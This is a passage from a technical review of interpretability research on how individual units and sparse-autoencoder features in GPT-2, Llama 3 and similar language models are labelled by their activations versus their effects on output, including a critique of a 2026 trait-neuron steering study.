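Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested whether such labels make sense to people. They sampled ten units from each layer of GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia, and asked graduate students to find patterns shared by at least four of each unit's 30 top tokens. One GPT-2 unit promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The students found a pattern for 36.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 and 55.1% in WikiLM, compared with 16% and 22.7% for random lists of weights. The labels therefore reflect something the models learned, though most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no pattern that the students could see. Geva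 and colleagues think these percentages are too low, because patterns in rare words and fragments are hard to spot.

Labels based on what units do to the output can also predict what happens when someone changes the network. Geva and colleagues strengthened the effect of ten units in GPT-2, chosen for what they promote, and the model produced almost 50% less toxic text.

They also concluded that these layers work mainly by raising tokens' scores rather than eliminating tokens. In a larger GPT-2, the ten strongest units in a layer added an average of 1.3 to the score of a token that was moving permanently into first place, but only 0.1 to that of a token losing first place. The losing token therefore fell mainly because others overtook it. Centred scores would have been better evidence than these raw ones, because a unit that adds 1.3 to every token's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

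### Units that suppress what excites them

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that units also commonly lower the scores of tokens, especially near the output. They studied versions of GPT-2 trained from five random starts and classified units by how their effects were spread across the vocabulary. Prediction units raise the scores of a small set of related tokens and leave most others alone, while suppression units lower the scores of such a set. Partition units raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, such as tokens that begin with a space and those that don't. Prediction units became more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression units outnumbered them in the last layers. Five models from another family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern.

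The two labels conflict most clearly for suppression units. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these units are active far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a unit that lowers the probability of years tends to be active just before "1970", so it would be labelled a year unit by its activity but an anti-year unit by its effect. They suggest that the unit becomes active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that it works with units that promote years to keep the final probability from being too high or too low. This would explain the conflict, but they didn't test it.

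Reading a unit's outgoing weights can also miss its effect altogether. Gurnee and colleagues found a unit in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually large outgoing weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. Each layer of GPT-2 adds to a running list of numbers, which the model divides by a measure of its overall size before computing the scores. The unit increases that size, which shrinks the differences between all the scores. If the difference between two tokens' scores shrinks from 2 to 1, for example, the odds between them fall from about 7.4:1 to 2.7:1. The unit makes the model less certain without favouring any token, so no list of promoted tokens could describe its effect.

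Units that respond alike in separately trained models, such as those Dravid and colleagues studied, may affect the output more than others do. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that switching off such units changed the model's predictions, while switching off all the rest changed them very little.

### How often do the two labels agree?

The best available figure comes from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), in which Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues had a language model describe thousands of features in four other models. Some of the features were hidden units, but most came from sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. One description of each feature was based on the texts that activated it most, and another on the tokens that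 its outgoing weights promoted.

They compared 100 autoencoder features by hand:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

A description of what excites a feature can differ from a description of what it does to the output, yet the two can fit together. For example, one feature was active for sentences about business competition and promoted words to do with war. Together, these descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

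The 41% probably overstates how often the descriptions agree, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared only descriptions that had passed two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write some sentences that should activate the feature and some that shouldn't, and the first group had to activate it more on average. In the output test, a model wrote text while the feature was forced to be highly active, and a judge had to use the description to tell that text from two others written with different features active. Input-based and output-based descriptions each did better on their own test, by 15 to 30 percentage points in the largest cases but much less in others. Combining the two usually gave the best results on both tests. The 41% is also for autoencoder features, and descriptions of ordinary hidden units might agree more or less often.

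Another advantage of outgoing weights is that we can use them to label a feature nobody has seen active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had seemed dead and used their output descriptions and promoted tokens to write new prompts. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the models' residual streams, but only 9% of those from their MLP layers.

### From selective units to the model's answers

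A 2026 experiment started from what excites units and then measured their effect. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave Llama 3 and other language models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion. For every hidden unit, they ranked the statements by the unit's activation and computed the average precision for each trait:

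average precision = the average, over the trait's statements, of the share of statements ranked at or above that one that belong to the trait

If a trait had only two statements and they came first and fourth in a unit's ranking, the unit's average precision for that trait would be (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. A score of 1 means that all the trait's statements rank above the others. Like the other measures based on ranking, average precision doesn't depend on the unit's scale.

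Harada and Hamada then raised the activations of the 30% of units most selective for a target trait and lowered those of the units selective for the statement's real trait. They first changed one layer and measured the effect with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the trait from the model's activations. For some traits, the probe switched to the target more than 80% of the time. They then asked the model itself to name the trait. When they changed only the layer that had worked well with the probe, the model almost never gave the target answer. When they changed units in every layer, it gave the target answer at most about half the time. Extraversion was the easiest trait to produce, and attempts to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality often led to "extraversion" instead.

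The strong effect on the probe isn't very surprising, because the probe had learned to read the same activations that the researchers were changing. The effect on the model's own answer, which is the better test of what the units do, was much weaker. The selection was also loose, since a group that includes 30% of the units must contain many with only a slight preference, and with just 60 statements, some units will seem selective by chance. Harada and Hamada tested only one-word answers from a list of five traits, so it is unknown whether the same units would change how a model writes freely.
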